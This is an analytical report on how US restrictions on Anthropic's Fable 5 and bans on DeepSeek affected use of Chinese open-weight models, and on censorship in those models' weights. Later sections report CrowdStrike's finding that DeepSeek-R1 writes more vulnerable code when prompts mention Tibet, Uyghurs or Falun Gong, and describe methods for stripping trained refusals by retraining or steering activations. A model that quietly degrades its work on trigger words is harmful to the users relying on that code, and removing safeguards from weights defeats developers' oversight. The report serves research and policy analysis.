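Relatively few businesses depended on Fable 5. In its first month back on sale, it accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the money they spent on them. Ramp's sample for these figures leans towards technology firms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at about half the price, accounted for 25% of the tokens that businesses bought from OpenAI. Ramp concludes that Fable 5's extra ability was not worth its price to most businesses. Cutting off a cheaper and more widely used model might have driven away many more customers.

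### A rival launched in the same week

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, became available on Vercel's gateway on 16 June, four days after the order. It was built for long, largely autonomous tasks, which customers often choose Claude for, and it was much cheaper than Opus 4.8. By the end of the month, its daily traffic had grown about fiftyfold. In the last week of June it was the gateway's eleventh most-used model, and on some days it reached seventh.

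Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, described the restrictions as an opening for Chinese companies. The timing fits, but a good, cheap model would have gained users even without the restrictions. Comparing GLM-5.2 with Chinese models released when no such order was in force would roughly separate the effect of the restrictions from that of the model's quality and price.

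| Model | Reached the gateway | Fable 5 available? | Early use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | May | Not yet released | Took DeepSeek from under 1% to 17% of tokens in its first month |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | No | 11th in the final week of June, up to 7th on single days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | Yes | 8th on the last full day of July |

GLM-5.2 did well, but no better than the other two models. If the order had given it a large boost, it should have outperformed them. The comparison is crude because the models differ in price and quality. Kimi K3 may have been the better product, and might have grown even faster during a cut-off.

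In GLM-5.2's first two weeks, its number of customers grew far faster than its token use, so many of them were only trying it out. This fits the view that restrictions push users to other models, since a company worried about losing Claude would test a replacement while keeping its main work on Claude. But people try most new models anyway.

### After access returned

If a restriction drives users away, some should return when it ends. After the restriction on Fable 5 ended, its daily traffic on Vercel's gateway returned almost exactly to its earlier level. Vercel concludes that the work returned but came from different customers, because nine in ten of the teams that used the model in July had never used it before.

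The high share of new teams in July does not show that the original users had left for good. Suppose 100 teams tried Fable 5 in June. If 1,000 teams used it in July, all of the original 100 could have returned, and nine in ten teams would still be new. If only 200 teams used it in July, at least 80 of the original 100 did not return. Vercel has not published monthly team counts, so either is possible. A large increase is plausible because teams had only four days to try the model in June and a whole month in July.

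DeepSeek and the other Chinese models kept growing after Fable 5 returned. DeepSeek overtook Google in July, and open-weight models reached their record share of the gateway in August. This suggests that the June order was not the Chinese models' main source of customers. If it had been, their growth should have slowed or partly reversed in July.

Businesses also moved away from expensive models more generally. Frontier models, the most advanced available, fell from about 53% of their use in early August to 45% by September, according to Ramp data reported by Fortune (2026). No comparable cut-off was in force by then, so price is a more likely cause.

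Customers change models so often that even a few percent of them leaving because of the order could go unnoticed. Among teams that ran more than 10 million tokens on Vercel's gateway in both June and July, three in four moved at least a tenth of their use from one model to another, and three in five moved at least a quarter.

Vercel could settle much of this with data it already has by comparing teams that used Fable 5 before 12 June with similar teams that had used only Opus 4.8. Both groups saw the same headlines and the launch of GLM-5.2, but only the Fable 5 teams lost a model they were using. If those teams moved more of their work to Chinese models over the next few weeks, the difference would be a fair estimate of the effect of losing the model.

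### Fear of the next cut-off

Even that comparison would leave out people who never used Fable 5 but now worry that the US government could cut off access to another American model. The strongest argument that restrictions push users toward foreign and open-weight systems depends on these people.

Paul Triolo, the consultant quoted earlier, told Gordon that no government had ever ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality. He expected buyers to consider non-American suppliers including France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere and "capable Chinese open-source models". Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research thought the order would increase the scale of Chinese open-weight models, but he also expected rich countries in the Middle East to try to build their own.

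Z.ai used the order in its advertising, writing on social media that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Its shares rose by more than 30% on the following Monday. Investors were also reacting to GLM-5.2, though, so the order's effect on the share price can't be separated from the model's, as with the usage figures.

Some users felt the same way. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of an AI music start-up, told the AFP news agency that losing Fable 5 had been a powerful moment for seeing open models as an alternative. Asharq Al-Awsat carried AFP's story, and PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) is based on it, so the two articles are not independent evidence of a shift.

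Foreign governments had more reason to worry than most companies. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received access to Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in their own software. European and Canadian leaders voiced alarm within days, according to *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026). Concern continued after the suspension ended. Four weeks later, the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warned that, until Congress acts, American developers' flagship products "can be suspended with little warning".

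A short cut-off could have a lasting effect by raising buyers' estimates of the risk of losing access. Before June, many foreign buyers may have put that risk close to zero. If a company thinks there is a 5% chance each year of losing its main model, and that the loss would cost it $1 million, it should be willing to pay up to $50,000 a year for a backup that would prevent the whole loss.

A downloaded open-weight model makes a good backup. A company could test GLM-5.2, keep a copy and go on using Claude for everything, and token counts would hardly show it. Fear of a cut-off may therefore lead companies to add a second supplier more often than to leave the first. Oren Michels, who runs Barndoor AI, told AFP that "no one buys only one" supplier's models any more. He said this had changed over the past year and a half, so the shift began well before the order.

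Contracts and national plans also change slowly. A ministry that signed a multiyear contract in 2025 may not choose again until 2027 or later, so its decision couldn't have shown up in July's usage figures. Better evidence would be new government tenders that require downloadable weights or a supplier from outside the United States, or a fall in the foreign share of Anthropic's customers as contracts come up for renewal.

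So far, the evidence for these delayed effects is mostly statements people made in June and July about what they expected or intended. None of the reactions Gordon collected mentions a government cancelling a contract or moving one to a Chinese supplier. South Korea launched its state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models before the order, so the order can't have caused the competition, though it may have strengthened support for it. Sung Kim, founder of the Korean developer Upstage, said just after the order that the country should become as self-reliant as it could.

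Later business data show little sign of a delayed move away from American suppliers, at least in the United States. Ramp found in July that companies buying AI for the first time were still choosing American suppliers. Growth in open-weight use came mainly from firms that already spent heavily on AI. Foreign companies might behave differently, since they have more reason to fear an American order, but Ramp doesn't cover them.

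Some buyers who wanted to depend less on Anthropic also looked to another American company. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences. That would protect it from a dispute between Washington and Anthropic, but not from a wider American restriction. OpenAI soon agreed to let the American government vet customers for GPT-5.6.

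## Bans on Chinese models and whether they hold users back

Governments use supplier bans to stop people from moving to foreign models. In the choice model, a perfect ban on Chinese models would remove them from the options, so nobody could switch to them, no matter how much they disliked another restriction. Most bans so far are much narrower, covering a government's own staff and computers and leaving everyone else free to use the models.

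### The order against DeepSeek

On 19 October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security released an order requiring civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they already had. Bot Mutiny reported that the order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". An agency therefore can't keep a chatbot that an American company built on a DeepSeek model. The department's main stated worry is that text typed into DeepSeek's own service goes to servers in China, where the authorities could demand it.

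The order does not apply to national security systems or systems that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Congress had already banned DeepSeek from intelligence systems in December 2025, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek. The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so it doesn't stop an agency from buying a model from Alibaba or Moonshot.

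Agencies that needed DeepSeek for critical work had 60 days to ask for an exception. The order carries a release date of 24 July, but the public didn't see it until 87 days later. If the 60 days ran from July, the deadline was 22 September. Agencies may have received and acted on the order in the summer, but most of their suppliers probably learned of it in October.

### What government staff were using

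Many US federal agencies blocked DeepSeek in early 2025. The Pentagon did so in January, after employees had used the chatbot on work computers for at least two days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Staff Used DeepSeek's Chatbot for Days Before Block* (2025). NASA, the Navy and the Departments of Energy, Transportation and Commerce blocked or banned it within about two months.

FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened* gives some idea of how much use these blocks prevented. The Department of Agriculture blocked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 and had recorded one attempt to reach it by mid-2025. It would not say whether anyone had tried before the block. White House staff also informally asked several agencies whether they used DeepSeek, and a former official said nothing significant came of it.

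So the October 2026 order probably changed little about how federal employees used chatbots. FedScoop's evidence is thin, though, because it comes from more than a year before the order, when far fewer Americans used Chinese models. It also counts only attempts to reach DeepSeek's own service, so it would have missed a contractor's tool that ran a DeepSeek model on American servers. Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, and comparing the 2025 and 2026 lists might show whether any tools disappeared.

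Another former official told FedScoop that Congress would do better to give federal staff good AI tools than to make Chinese models harder to use, because staff with good tools would have no reason to turn to "worse Chinese models".

Other governments restricted DeepSeek at about the same time. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on their computers in February 2025, and Taiwan and Australia also kept it off government systems. Italy's data protection authority, which had blocked ChatGPT two years earlier, went further and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

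Texas, New York and Virginia had all restricted DeepSeek by mid-February 2025. Virginia's order forbids state employees to use it on state devices and forbids anyone to use it over the state's wireless networks, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). A visitor to a state office can get around the network ban by switching to mobile data. Lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas proposed banning DeepSeek and other Chinese models from state devices.

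Chinese models' share of American companies' traffic on OpenRouter rose several-fold in the year after these early bans. The increase shows that a government's decision to avoid a product does little to discourage others from using it when it is cheap and improving. It isn't evidence that the bans failed, because they didn't apply to private companies.

### Blacklisting and sanctions

The United States has considered two measures that would hurt Chinese developers more than a ban on government use. One is the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign companies that American suppliers can't sell to without a hard-to-get licence. In 2025, a committee of several agencies approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies. The Trump administration then held back because it feared worsening relations with Beijing, according to *US holds off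 blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 17 June 2026).

A listing would limit what DeepSeek can buy from Americans. It would not directly forbid Americans to use DeepSeek's models, because a person who downloads free weights isn't selling the company anything. It could still reduce use over time if it left DeepSeek with too few chips to improve its models or serve its customers. It might also deter companies that don't want to justify relying on a blacklisted supplier to their lawyers or investors.

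The other measure is financial sanctions, which the Treasury administers. In July 2026, China's commerce ministry attacked an American plan to investigate and possibly sanction Chinese AI companies, according to *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026) in the Chinese state-run paper Global Times. Full sanctions usually forbid Americans to do any business with a company, so under them American customers could no longer pay DeepSeek for its service. American sanctions law exempts much of the exchange of published information, but it is unclear whether that exemption would protect someone who downloads a model's free weights.

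Officials were also discussing an outright ban that month, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, government sources told Axios that procurement rules, the threat of the Entity List and public pressure might persuade American companies to drop Chinese models without a ban. The companies would then be enforcing the restriction themselves, even if the government never carried out its threat.

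### Apps, services and weights

How well a ban works depends on what it removes.

| What the government bans | Who can enforce it | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| The app | Apple and Google, through their app stores | Installed copies and the website |
| The developer's own service | Internet providers, or an employer's network staff | VPNs, and the same model from another host |
| Copies on American clouds | The cloud companies | Foreign hosts and private copies |
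| Downloaded copies | Officials who search private machines | Most private use |

Apps are the easiest form of access to remove because nearly everyone gets them from two companies. South Korea had DeepSeek's app removed from the app stores for about two months in 2025, but people who already had it could keep using it.

Blocking a service means stopping traffic to the developer's servers. An employer can do this on its own network, though the Department of Transportation had trouble at first finding all of DeepSeek's web addresses, according to FedScoop. A country would need something like China's Great Firewall, which the United States doesn't have, and people could still get around it with VPNs.

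Neither of these bans affects a Chinese model on an American company's servers. Microsoft began offering DeepSeek's R1 model on its own cloud in January 2025, the same week that the Department of Agriculture used Microsoft's security software to block DeepSeek. Suppose a contractor sells an agency a document-summarising tool that runs R1 on Microsoft's cloud. Nobody would have installed DeepSeek's app, no text would reach DeepSeek's servers, and the agency's network logs would record only traffic to an American company.

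The October order seems to cover this tool, because it extends to third-party products. But the agency has to find out which model the tool uses, and usually only the contractor can tell it. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, described such third-party products as a major tracking problem. The main security argument is also weaker here because the documents never leave the United States, although the department suggested that the models themselves might contain malware.

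The order's scope is unclear. The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an AI-written audit, found that the six-page text never mentions "weights" or defines "implementations". "Developed using" DeepSeek could mean that a product calls a DeepSeek model when it runs, or it could include any program written with DeepSeek's help, a question raised in a news report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026). On the broad reading, an agency would have to know which coding assistant every supplier's programmers had used, and nobody could check that from the finished software.

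The same report warns that an agency could use DeepSeek by accident through a gateway such as OpenRouter, which chooses among providers automatically. The risk is probably smaller than this suggests, because the feature the report quotes chooses a host for the model the customer requested. A customer who requests Claude still gets Claude. An agency would be at risk mainly if it also let the gateway choose the model.

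To extend a ban beyond government use, officials could order American cloud companies to stop hosting Chinese models. Large cloud companies are easy to find and have a lot to lose, so most would obey. Customers could then turn to hosts abroad. Tom's Hardware notes that companies might also run the models through foreign subsidiaries, though identity checks at cloud providers and American export controls that apply abroad would make this harder.

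Governments have no practical way to control copies that people have already downloaded, because an engineer can rename a model or train it further until it is hard to recognise. But few people own the chips to run the largest models, so a hosting ban could cut off most American use of a model such as Kimi K3 even if private copies remained. Such a ban would have almost no effect on the small Qwen models that run on a laptop, or on large companies with their own data centres.

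### Whether private firms will follow the government

Some people expect the DeepSeek order to reduce private use as well. Experts cited in The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) said it could influence which models software firms, cloud providers and other businesses choose. The order would affect these businesses most directly through government contracts.

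The order is based on a 2018 law that lets the government exclude risky suppliers. Officials first used the law in 2025, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company. According to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, the law's standard contract clause bars contractors from supplying banned products to the government or using them to perform the contract. The clause applies only to the contract work, so a consulting firm could use Claude for a federal client and DeepSeek for a supermarket.

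The rules against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei were stricter. A 2018 law barred federal contractors from using its equipment even in work unrelated to the government. Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) compares that law to the position Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth took against Anthropic early in 2026. By that comparison, the government threatened business customers of Anthropic, an American developer, with a broader restriction than it later imposed on DeepSeek's customers.

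Even the narrower clause could discourage companies from using DeepSeek, because it can be hard to separate a company's work on a federal contract from its other work. If programmers use one coding assistant for all their projects, a company may find it simpler to ban DeepSeek everywhere than to prove that nobody used it on a federal project.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a company could halve its AI bill for private customers by moving to DeepSeek, roughly what Coinbase achieved with Chinese models, but would have to spend $100,000 a year to keep its federal work separate. The move would save money only if the company spent more than $200,000 a year on AI for those customers. A company spending $1 million would come out $400,000 ahead, while one spending $100,000 would lose $50,000.

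The value of a company's federal contracts matters too. If using DeepSeek brought even a 1% yearly chance of losing $40 million in federal business, the expected loss of $400,000 would cancel the larger company's gain. The order should therefore deter mainly firms that spend little on AI and firms that earn a lot from the government. A start-up with no federal customers doesn't have this reason to avoid DeepSeek. Because a few heavy users produce most of the Chinese models' traffic, the order could deter thousands of firms and barely change the token counts.

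The opposing view is that bans like this raise costs without stopping anyone. Chinese state media have made this claim most boldly. In 2025, Global Times' *Containment of China tech will be futile, expert says* contrasted politicians' efforts to ban DeepSeek with industry's eagerness to adopt it. After the October order, the same paper carried the commerce ministry's statement that Chinese AI companies are "widely welcomed by users globally". The ministry was defending China's industry and offered no figures.

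Chinese models' share of OpenRouter's tokens was slightly higher in mid-November than in early October, before the order became public. This is only weak evidence that the order did not deter users, because OpenRouter's customers are spread around the world, most of them have nothing to do with the US government, and a month is a short time for a large company to change suppliers. The share also covers all Chinese developers, so customers could have switched from DeepSeek to Moonshot without lowering it. A much better test would compare DeepSeek's usage among American firms with and without federal contracts.

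### Why American AI companies opposed a ban

In July 2026, when officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, several companies that compete with those models argued against it. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing". The next day Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, shared an open letter defending open-weight models. Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity signed it, and OpenAI's name appeared on a later version.

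Huang argued that open models improve safety and cybersecurity, speed up innovation and let countries control their own AI. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, which also signed, said that Chinese models could put pressure on prices. He thought everyone in the field would welcome that, given how much companies now spend on AI. He also warned that a ban would set "an awful precedent".

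Forlini doubts that principle was the main motive. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and its largest customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are trying to depend on it less. Replit builds its products on other companies' models, so it benefits when good models are cheap. Microsoft also earns money by hosting them.

OpenAI's opposition to a ban is surprising, since a ban would have removed some of its cheapest competitors. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared a government that decides which models companies may offer. That fear was reasonable, because weeks earlier officials had forced Fable 5 off the market, and OpenAI had needed to work closely with them before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. If Forlini is right, the June order made American companies more willing to defend their Chinese rivals.

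Anthropic did not sign the letter. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he too opposed banning open models, and that he considered a ban protectionist and ineffective. He preferred to limit chip exports to China, stop Chinese companies from training on American models' answers, and require stronger safety tests for open and closed models alike. He disagreed with the letter about security, and thought wide access to powerful models was at least as likely to give an advantage to attackers as to defenders.

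## Whether censorship survives when a model is downloaded

A ban is hard to enforce against private copies of a Chinese model, and China's internet regulator can't easily control them either. Someone who downloads a model avoids the filters on the developer's service but keeps any limits trained into the weights. How much less restricted the download is than the official service therefore depends on where the developer put the limits, which varies widely between models.

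### The service and the weights

The official app for DeepSeek's R1 has filters that check the user's messages and the model's replies, and they interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). DeepSeek's paid API has a filter too. When researchers asked the API in Chinese to comment on 646 sensitive topics, it sometimes returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk", according to *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025). Filters can also affect people who reach a model through another company's service. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max, accessed through OpenRouter, returned errors on sensitive questions.

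None of these filters is included when a model is downloaded, but R1 still censors heavily without them. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) tested the released model with 30 questions on each of 96 subjects that are sensitive in China. R1 censored every answer on 66 of those subjects. The lowest censorship rate for any subject was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward.

The same team collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored and that three American models had not flagged as harmful. R1 openly refused fewer than 3% of them. It answered the rest with a stock reply praising China or repeating the country's official position, and skipped the written reasoning it normally produces first. Because the collection includes only questions that R1 censored, it can't show how often R1 censors in general. It is more useful for comparing R1 with other models.

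| Model | Where the researchers ran it | Share of the 10,030 questions censored |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Released weights | 100%, by selection |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Microsoft's cloud | 13.4% |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | Released weights | 0.13% (clear refusals only) |
| Six small models trained on R1's answers | Released weights | 0.15% to 0.30% |

QwQ provides the clearest comparison of a hosted and a downloaded model. The downloaded copy clearly refused only 13 questions, while the same model on Alibaba's official website was much stricter. Naseh and colleagues give no refusal rate for the website, so the size of the difference is unknown. Switching from the website to the download would avoid most open refusals with QwQ but would make little difference with R1.

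Censorship also depends on the kind of task. When R1 summarised and translated 1,965 articles that censors had removed from the Chinese internet, the researchers saw no sign of censorship in the results. A company that uses R1 to process documents may therefore never notice that the model is censored.

### Other languages and other countries

Just Security argues that a locally hosted Chinese model still carries the Communist Party's talking points. The extent depends partly on the language of the question. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

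Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, reports that Zhipu's GLM-Z1 accurately answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused some of the same topics in Chinese. Chinese training can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft's Phi-4 also refused more often in Chinese. But the Chinese test had only 16 questions, so Phi-4's 18.8% refusal rate was three refusals.

China's rules mainly concern what models say about China, but they also seem to affect answers about other countries. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by a researcher at the Bratislava institute CEIAS, tested four Chinese models with the same 40 questions about 37 places. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence on the subject and then described China's peaceful development under the Communist Party.

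Claude scored each answer by how much unnecessary material about China had displaced material about the country in question. Questions about food, geography and education produced normal answers. On sensitive subjects such as human rights, Kimi switched to official Chinese messaging about a third of the time and DeepSeek V3.2 about a quarter. It made no difference whether the country was friendly or hostile to China.

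The researcher then repeated the questions in Mandarin. On the ten most affected subjects, the average share of answers that China had substantially taken over rose from 24% to 59%.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

A buyer who tested GLM-5 only in English would miss most of the problem. Qwen's low figures cover only answers about other countries, so they don't show that it is uncensored. On questions about Taiwan, which CEIAS counted separately, 97.5% of Qwen's answers failed. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, it first said that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

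The CEIAS test ran the models on OpenRouter, where some hosts may add their own instructions, and used each question only once in each language. It therefore doesn't establish whether a private copy would respond the same way. A private copy probably would to some extent, because a keyword filter would normally block an answer rather than write a new one about China, and R1's weights produce very similar stock replies without any filter.

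### Sensitive words and insecure code

Political restrictions in a model's weights may also affect its work on nonpolitical tasks. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested R1's original weights directly, so that filters in DeepSeek's app and API couldn't influence the results.

The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and varied the general instructions that came with them. One version told R1 that it was writing code for a financial institution based in Tibet, and others mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. These details didn't change the tasks. The team ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another AI model then rated the security of the code. It was 91% accurate at judging whether code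 was vulnerable on 85 answers that a person had also scored.

Without the added phrases, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 16% for one Western open model, according to Lawfare. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. That is an increase of about eight percentage points, or one extra flawed program in every twelve. CrowdStrike describes it as an increase of almost 50%, measured relative to the starting rate.

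Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is about 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. With 121 versions, some sizeable differences would appear by chance, and CrowdStrike doesn't report correcting for this. The pattern is more persuasive than the highest figure, because the phrases that made the code significantly less secure included Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong.

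R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Its written reasoning often included a detailed plan for the program, followed by a one-line refusal. Since no outside filter was running, the refusals must have come from the weights.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write bad code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate these names with something negative, and that this association made its code worse, but says it lacks the information to establish the cause. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. One way to test the explanation would be to repeat the experiment on a version of R1 with its political restrictions removed and see whether the difference disappears.

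CrowdStrike warned that newer models such as Qwen3 and Kimi K2 could have similar biases, but its published results cover only R1 and one smaller model derived from it. DeepSeek has replaced R1 several times since, so the 27.2% figure may not apply to the models that companies use now.

### What derived models inherit

Many companies build on a Chinese model instead of running it as released. They can train the downloaded weights further (fine-tuning) or train a different model on the Chinese model's answers (distillation). Liu and colleagues point out that restrictions in the weights are copied along with them, so a fine-tuned model starts out with all of the original's limits. A distilled model learns only from the answers it is given.

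DeepSeek made the six small distilled models in the first table by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. They censored almost nothing in English. But when Frank had people review 32 Chinese-language answers from the seven-billion-parameter model, which is based on Qwen-7B, the reviewers found party propaganda in 78%. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) includes an example in which the same model, when asked how to brainwash someone, praised China's "core socialist values".

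Some of that slant may come from Qwen rather than R1. In Frank's test, another Qwen model of the same size used the party's framing in 94% of its answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that a distilled version built on Meta's Llama stated falsehoods much less often than R1 itself, and suggests that the uncensored Llama base may be the reason.

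A model can learn to censor from very few examples. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples and trained a Qwen model on the mixture. The new model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan and also began to censor other sensitive subjects. Its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so a company that checked only those scores would not notice the censorship.

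A model trained on a censored model's answers may not inherit the censorship if those answers aren't about politics. CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS on financial answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. It then compared the models' answers to 152 pairs of questions. Each pair matched a question about China with a similar one about somewhere else, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. On the main political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for the China questions and their counterparts differed by 45 points out of 100, as cgorlla reports in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. Every new model stayed within one point of the American model it was built on.

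This result is reassuring for a bank that wants a cheap financial model, but the test was narrow. The training examples contained nothing politically sensitive about China, and the study covered only one pair of models, as Albergotti (2026) notes in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. CTGT plans to test a Chinese model trained on another Chinese model's answers, and expects that censorship is more likely to carry over in that case.

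CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, told Albergotti that financial firms had hesitated to use models based on Chinese ones, partly because inherited censorship might distort their results. They wondered, for example, how such a model would describe risk in China's property market. This is one of the few signs that censorship itself puts business buyers off. But Gorlla's company sells customised models that aren't based on Chinese ones, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

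Fine-tuning can also weaken censorship by accident. Casademunt and colleagues found that training a censored Qwen model on ordinary chat examples made it more truthful about sensitive subjects. It became less truthful when they used DeepSeek's answers to the same questions.

A derived model can also lose the original's refusals but keep other effects. The Llama-based 70-billion-parameter version of R1 had the lowest censorship rate of the six models in Naseh and colleagues' test, but CrowdStrike found that it often reacted more strongly than R1 to political words in coding tasks.

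### Removing the limits

Because the weights are public, anyone with enough skill and computing power can try to remove the limits. One approach is to train the model further on factual answers to questions it used to avoid. Another is to weaken patterns associated with political topics in the numbers the model computes while it processes a question.

Perplexity, an American AI search company, took the first approach with R1 1776, its altered version of R1. It identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model on 40,000 prompts about them. Perplexity reports in the model card that it checked the result on more than 1,000 examples, using human reviewers and AI judges, and that the model matched R1 on tests of mathematics and reasoning. In Naseh and colleagues' test, R1 1776 censored none of the 10,030 questions.

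The retraining may have made R1 1776's answers less accurate. Naseh and colleagues compared its answers to 600 of the questions with uncensored answers they had obtained from the original R1. Two OpenAI models served as judges. One rated the original R1's answer more accurate 58% of the time, and the other did so 62.5% of the time. In one example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

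These percentages show which answer the judges preferred, not how many errors each model made. Naseh and colleagues also had some reason to hope R1 1776 would lose, because they were comparing it with their own way around the censorship. Still, a model can do as well as before in mathematics and be less reliable on the subjects the retraining was meant to fix, and Perplexity's ability tests would not have caught that.

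Frank tried the second approach on four small models. After the change, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B stopped refusing, but only about 1% of its answers were accurate, and 39% described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Some tests used changes strong enough to make the text incoherent, so the average overstates the damage from a milder change. Even so, the pattern for political sensitivity in this model seems to overlap with its knowledge of the events.

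Frank reports that the other three models answered mostly factually, but the improvement was small. Fully accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive ones fell from six to four. One of the three was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which wasn't trained to meet Chinese rules.

*Refusal Steering* (2025) reports a more encouraging example from a larger model, Qwen3-Next-80B. The original model refused to say what young Chinese people think of their political system. The altered version gave a balanced answer, with no anti-Chinese propaganda.

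### Refusals, slant and missing facts

A model that no longer refuses may still give a slanted or incomplete answer, so researchers need to measure these things separately.

| What they measure | How | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Count the replies that decline to answer | Misses slanted and evasive answers |
| Slant | Have people or an AI model rate each reply, for example from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda) | Raters disagree |
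| Facts | Check each reply against a list of known facts and count those it mentions, omits or contradicts | Depends on a reliable list |

Frank's figures for Qwen show that counting refusals can miss censorship. In Chinese, Qwen3-8B refused 25% of sensitive questions in April 2025. Two small Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none, but their answers had the maximum propaganda score of 5, which removing refusals would not change.

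The scores are rough because a single AI judge produced them from 16 questions per model, and Frank found that AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as people did. Small samples can also mislead. In a test with eight questions, Kimi K2's refusal rate appeared to be 88 percentage points higher for questions about China than for similar questions about other countries. With 32 questions, the gap was nine points.

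Casademunt and colleagues chose 90 questions that a Qwen model answered especially badly and compiled more than 1,500 facts that good answers could include. In ten attempts at each question, a small Qwen3 model produced 26% of the facts. After training that encouraged honesty in general, it produced 73%.

The training examples did not mention the censored topics, so these facts must already have been in the model. Much of the censorship therefore hides knowledge without erasing it, which helps anyone who wants to recover it. But no method the team tried removed all the false statements, and facts missing from the original training data would have to come from a new source, such as further training or a web search.

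The 73% figure combines ten attempts. An ordinary user, who asks once, would see fewer of the facts, along with any false claims in that answer.

### Who runs an altered version

There is little evidence on how many people use altered models. Perplexity's Hugging Face page for R1 1776 lists 57,030 downloads in a single month but doesn't say which month. Chinese models as a whole averaged about 88 million downloads a month in the year to March 2026, according to Lambert and Brand's totals, so the R1 1776 figure is less than 0.1% of the monthly average.

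That comparison understates the use of altered models. R1 1776 has 671 billion parameters and needs data-centre hardware, while most downloads of Chinese models are of small Qwen models. For a time, people could also use R1 1776 through Perplexity's API without downloading it, and hobbyists publish many other altered models. But download counts include automated downloads, so the 57,030 counted may represent far fewer people.

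In the discussion of CTGT's study, cgorlla wrote that most users and companies do not choose models with their refusals removed by default. Vercel's gateway data also suggest this. Its figures for Chinese models cover only the developers' own services, where the developers' filters can still apply.

Most users have little reason to look for an altered version. It offers a programmer no obvious advantage, and someone who wants frank answers about Chinese politics can download an American model such as GPT-OSS instead.

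## What migration means for safety standards

Few people look for a model with its limits removed, but anyone who switches from a closed model to an open-weight one may lose some protection. The company behind a closed model can test it before release, monitor it for dangerous use, fix its safeguards and withdraw it. A developer that publishes its model's weights can still test the model before release, but it can't do the other three for copies that people have downloaded.

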